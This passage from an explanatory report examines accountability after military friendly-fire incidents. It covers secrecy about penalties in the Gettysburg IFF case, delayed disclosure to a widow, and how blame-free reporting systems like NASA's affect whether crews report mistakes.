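The same argument does not justify hiding who was punished. In the *Gettysburg* case, while engineers were still correcting the IFF fault, officials told reporters that it affected ships across the fleet. Yet they kept the penalties secret, which would have been far less useful to an enemy. Privacy is a better reason to withhold junior sailors' names, but the Navy could have protected it by publishing penalties by role, such as "the commanding officer" or "a radar operator".

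Secrecy can also harm the families it is supposed to spare. NPR (2023) describes Robert Zurheide, a Marine killed by a mortar round in Iraq in 2004. His friends soon began telling his widow, Elena, that he had been killed by friendly fire, and one said his command had ordered him to keep quiet. The Marine Corps told her in 2007 and said it had punished no one. In Britain, an inquest into a soldier's death in the A-10 attack near Basra stalled because the United States would not let the coroner show the cockpit video in court. A newspaper published the video in February 2007, and the coroner ruled the following month that the soldier had been unlawfully killed.

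### Whether blame discourages reporting

People who expect punishment may hide their mistakes. Suppose a force suspends automatic fire after four wrong "hostile" labels in 10,000 friendly flights. If the system produces 12 but frightened crews report only three, the force leaves automatic fire on.

Civil aviation reduces this fear by separating reports from punishment. If American pilots report a mistake to a system run by NASA within ten days, the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The American armed forces also run safety investigations, in which witnesses can speak in confidence, separately from legal investigations that can lead to discipline.

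Too little accountability can also damage trust. The *Gettysburg* investigators found that aircrew were upset because nobody seemed to be held accountable for the shootdown or to be working to prevent another, and the aviators' accounts appeared on social media. Information about the ship's IFF faults had also not reached the right people, though there is no public evidence that fear of blame was the reason.

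A force can protect crews who promptly report a wrong label or a failed sensor and still discipline anyone who conceals one or alters a log. It should not protect an owner who receives such a report and does nothing, because the report proves that the owner knew about the problem.
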